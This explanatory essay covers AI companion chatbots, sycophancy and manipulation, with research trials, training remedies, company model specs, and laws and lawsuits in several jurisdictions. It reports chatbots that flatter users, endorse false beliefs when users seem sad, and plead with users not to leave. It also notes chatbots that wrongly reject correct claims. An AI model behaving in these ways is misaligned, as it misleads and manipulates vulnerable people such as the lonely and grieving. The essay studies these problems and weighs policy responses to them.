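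Aligning an AI system with its users usually means making it do what they want, on the assumption that their wants stay the same. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with the system changes both what users want and how they judge it, so developers are trying to match wants that keep changing. They call for socioaffective alignment, which takes into account how users and the system influence each other. They describe three dilemmas, each connected to a basic psychological need.

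Competence, the need to master things, can set a person's present wants against their future ones. Ruth wants comfort now, but later she may wish that someone had questioned her. A developer could give weight to both:

reward = approval now + *w* × benefit later

Suppose the comforting reply scores 8 for approval and 3 for later benefit, and the reply that asks about the care home scores 5 and 7. The comforting reply wins if 8 + 3*w* is greater than 5 + 7*w*, which is true when *w* is below 0.75. Training on immediate ratings in effect sets *w* to zero. But no technical method can find the right value, and someone whose husband died yesterday may need comfort more than a useful question.

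Autonomy is the need to make one's own choices. After a year with his chatbot companion, Walter may sincerely prefer it to the bowls club. He may have discovered what he likes, or the chatbot may have changed him in a way he would object to. Kirk and colleagues suggest helping users recognise patterns they would not endorse if they knew about them. That test is useful, but the relationship may also have influenced the judgement Walter would use to apply it.

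An AI companion may partly satisfy the need to belong, or relatedness, but could also leave people less able to handle compromise and conflict with others. Loneliness often comes before a strong attachment to AI, so the two could reinforce each other. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as people with a neutral one did.

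The needs can also conflict. A chatbot that kept urging Walter to go to the bowls club might make him less lonely while ignoring what he said he wanted.

### The case for permitting artificial companionship

People who have nobody to talk to often have no realistic alternative to a chatbot. Walter's friends have died, his daughter works nights, and an hour with a therapist would cost more than a year of his companion. Talking to a companion for fifteen minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and some students credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Taking a companion away can also hurt people, as Replika's users found in 2023.

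Adults also have a right to make choices that others think unwise. Few people think the state should stop them from crying over novels or talking to their dogs. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, in which people often work hard to charm each other.

Tact also has social value. Cohen counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad because this "social lubricant" is so important to cooperation. A rule against all undeserved praise would forbid a friend's white lie, and it might lead chatbots to respond to grieving people by correcting them.

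The evidence partly supports this case. Companions do relieve loneliness, but in the week-long trial most of the relief had gone by the next day. Such brief relief may still be worth having, as an evening at the cinema is. Participants in these trials were mostly students and general samples of adults, so the results can't show whether companions help or harm the most isolated people over several years.

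The argument from choice is strongest for an adult who knows what he is paying for. It doesn't justify a chatbot pleading with Walter to stay when he says goodbye, because he has already chosen to leave. It is also weaker when users can't see what is influencing them, and in Sun and Wang's experiment people barely noticed that a chatbot was adjusting its opinions to match theirs.

The friend can tell that praising a poem at a party is harmless and that praising the angry message to the family would not be, but a chatbot has only Ruth's description to go on. Ruth also has other friends who may tell her the truth, while the same chatbot may be flattering millions of people in private. These are reasons for chatbots to disagree tactfully, but they don't justify making chatbots cold.

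### Changing how chatbots answer

Developers can reduce sycophancy through training. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts written to provoke them. That October it reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the earlier version. OpenAI designed both tests, and they measured only the model's replies, so they can't show whether users became less reliant.

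Simple training can make models less sycophantic. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google did this with invented examples in which the truth of a claim had nothing to do with the user's opinion. Training models to be warmer can have the opposite effect. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2025 that warmer versions of five models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and were especially likely to endorse a false belief when the user seemed sad.

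Instructing a model takes less work than training it, but Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling a model to put accuracy first can also make it colder. Users can reword their own messages too. In 2026, Magda Dubois and colleagues found that models were less sycophantic when users asked questions than when they made statements. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Ruth could therefore ask whether her message was fair instead of saying that it was.

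A chatbot can also disagree too much. Suppose that users make 100 claims, of which 80 are right. At first, the chatbot accepts half of the wrong claims and rejects 2% of the right ones. After a change, it accepts only 10% of the wrong claims but rejects 10% of the right ones:

errors before = 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.02 = 11.6

errors after = 20 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.1 = 10

A test that used only wrong claims would show an 80% improvement, even though the total number of errors has hardly changed. Developers need to test both whether a chatbot agrees with people who are right and whether it corrects people who are wrong.

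### Rewarding what happens later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode aimed at long-term well-being. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeating it every few days for weeks may delay an honest look at the relationship, and no rating of a single reply would penalise the repetition.

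Anderson and colleagues describe three increasingly resource-intensive ways to reward better outcomes. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective. The second is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to ask people days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret. The longer developers wait to ask, the harder it is to know which reply made the difference.

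They report no trial of such a mode, but some evidence supports the principle. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained an AI shopping adviser on feedback that simulated customers gave after learning how their purchase had turned out. Real people who used this adviser were more satisfied, and more often got what they needed, than people whose adviser had learned from immediate feedback. Such feedback could take much longer to collect in a case like Ruth's, because she may not know for years whether she was right to apologise, whereas a shopper soon finds out whether a television has the right socket.

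Following up with users later can reveal problems that immediate ratings miss. In a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 British adults talked to a chatbot about either a personal problem or hobbies. About three quarters of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but two to three weeks later they were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

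Anderson and colleagues also want users to choose a role for the chatbot. A "concierge" would do as they ask, a "collaborator" would think with them and a "coach" would challenge them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. Some people seem to want this, since nearly half of those who tried all three chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the neutral or challenging one. But the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one.

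One objection is that such a mode would be paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose it and could leave it, but admit that default settings and labels can still steer people. They also accept that follow-up questions about people's lives create a privacy risk, and propose collecting as little data as possible, with users' consent.

### Breaks, warnings and goodbyes

Reminders to take a break are easy to add, but evidence from other products suggests that people mostly ignore them. In 2014 Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths studied a pop-up message that interrupted online slot-machine players after 1,000 games in a row. Only about 1% of the players who reached that point stopped there, though that was nine times as many as before the message was added.

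Limits that people set for themselves seem to work better. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported in 2022 on an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who could set daily limits for their apps used social media and similar apps 16% less over 12 weeks. This suggests that many people want help to resist what they want in the moment. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with companion chatbots, which people may find harder to stop using.

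Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are less promising, since most users already know this. In 2026 Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warned, without having run a trial, that such reminders could even distress isolated people by telling them, as they confide in a chatbot, that nobody is there.

Warning people about sycophancy makes more sense. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who took it into account were much less likely to spiral into false beliefs. But real people don't always recognise sycophancy in a reply they like, so a specific prompt, such as asking Ruth what Helen would say about the quarrel, might help more than a general warning.

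Better evidence supports removing a chatbot's pleas to stay when people say goodbye. In the experiment, people left sooner after a neutral reply than after any of the manipulative ones. This change also has few side effects, because a chatbot can still say goodnight warmly without the plea.

Removing the pleas won't remove all of the guilt. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. They suggest giving relationships a gentler ending. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset children. Others grew up, found a partner and moved away. Nobody has tested whether a similar story would help people like Walter leave a companion.

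### What companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or always agree with them. The October 2025 version also tells them to support users' ties with other people, even when a user regards the assistant as a companion.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out sycophancy and any attempt to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and help the person find support elsewhere. This is close to what Kirk and colleagues recommend.

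Companies' products don't always match these documents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, was one of the better models in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, but failed in more than a quarter of the scenarios.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind minors regularly to take a break (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one (Olshan, *Looking ahead to 2026*, 2025).

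A second California law, SB 1119, goes further for minors. It sets time limits and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the bill.

New York will regulate the social cues themselves. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 features that companies may not offer to minors, including flattery or sycophancy, emotional appeals, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Although the law uses the word "companion", it covers most general assistants, with exceptions for limited uses such as customer service.

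Adults can still have these features, but only after the company has checked their age, and saying they are over 18 is not enough. Walter would have to prove his age to keep his companion.

The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, and researchers define them differently. Some of its other bans could prevent useful help. A chatbot may not ask a minor about their emotions unless it is responding directly to something they wrote. It also may not use personal or health information from an earlier session, so it could not follow up the next day with a teenager who had mentioned self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that technology and business groups strongly opposed the bill.

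The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, whatever the user's age. The ban covers hidden, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to the Act's introductory text, the ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

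Ordinary flattery or a single plea at bedtime would rarely meet that standard. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, although a lawyer might argue that it is part of Walter's social situation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a much more serious case, in which a Belgian widow said that her husband would still be alive if he had not talked to a chatbot called Eliza. It describes the case as almost a textbook example of AI manipulation. A court would still have to decide whether the conversations caused his death.

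In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate people. The draft would bar companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts or cause dependence, and would require them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to stop when a user asked to leave, without getting in the way. Of all these rules, this last requirement most directly addresses apps that plead with users to stay, and it would protect adults as well as children.

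### Lawsuits

Courts have not yet decided how far existing law covers these harms. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection law (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT led to his death. Character.AI and Google have settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots (New York State Senate, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*), but a settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

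Consumer protection law may suit these cases better than a ban on manipulation would. Liability under it generally depends on whether a company's product or promises misled people, so a court need not decide whether a chatbot can have intentions. But families who seek damages for a death must still show that the chatbot contributed to it, which is as hard in court as in research.
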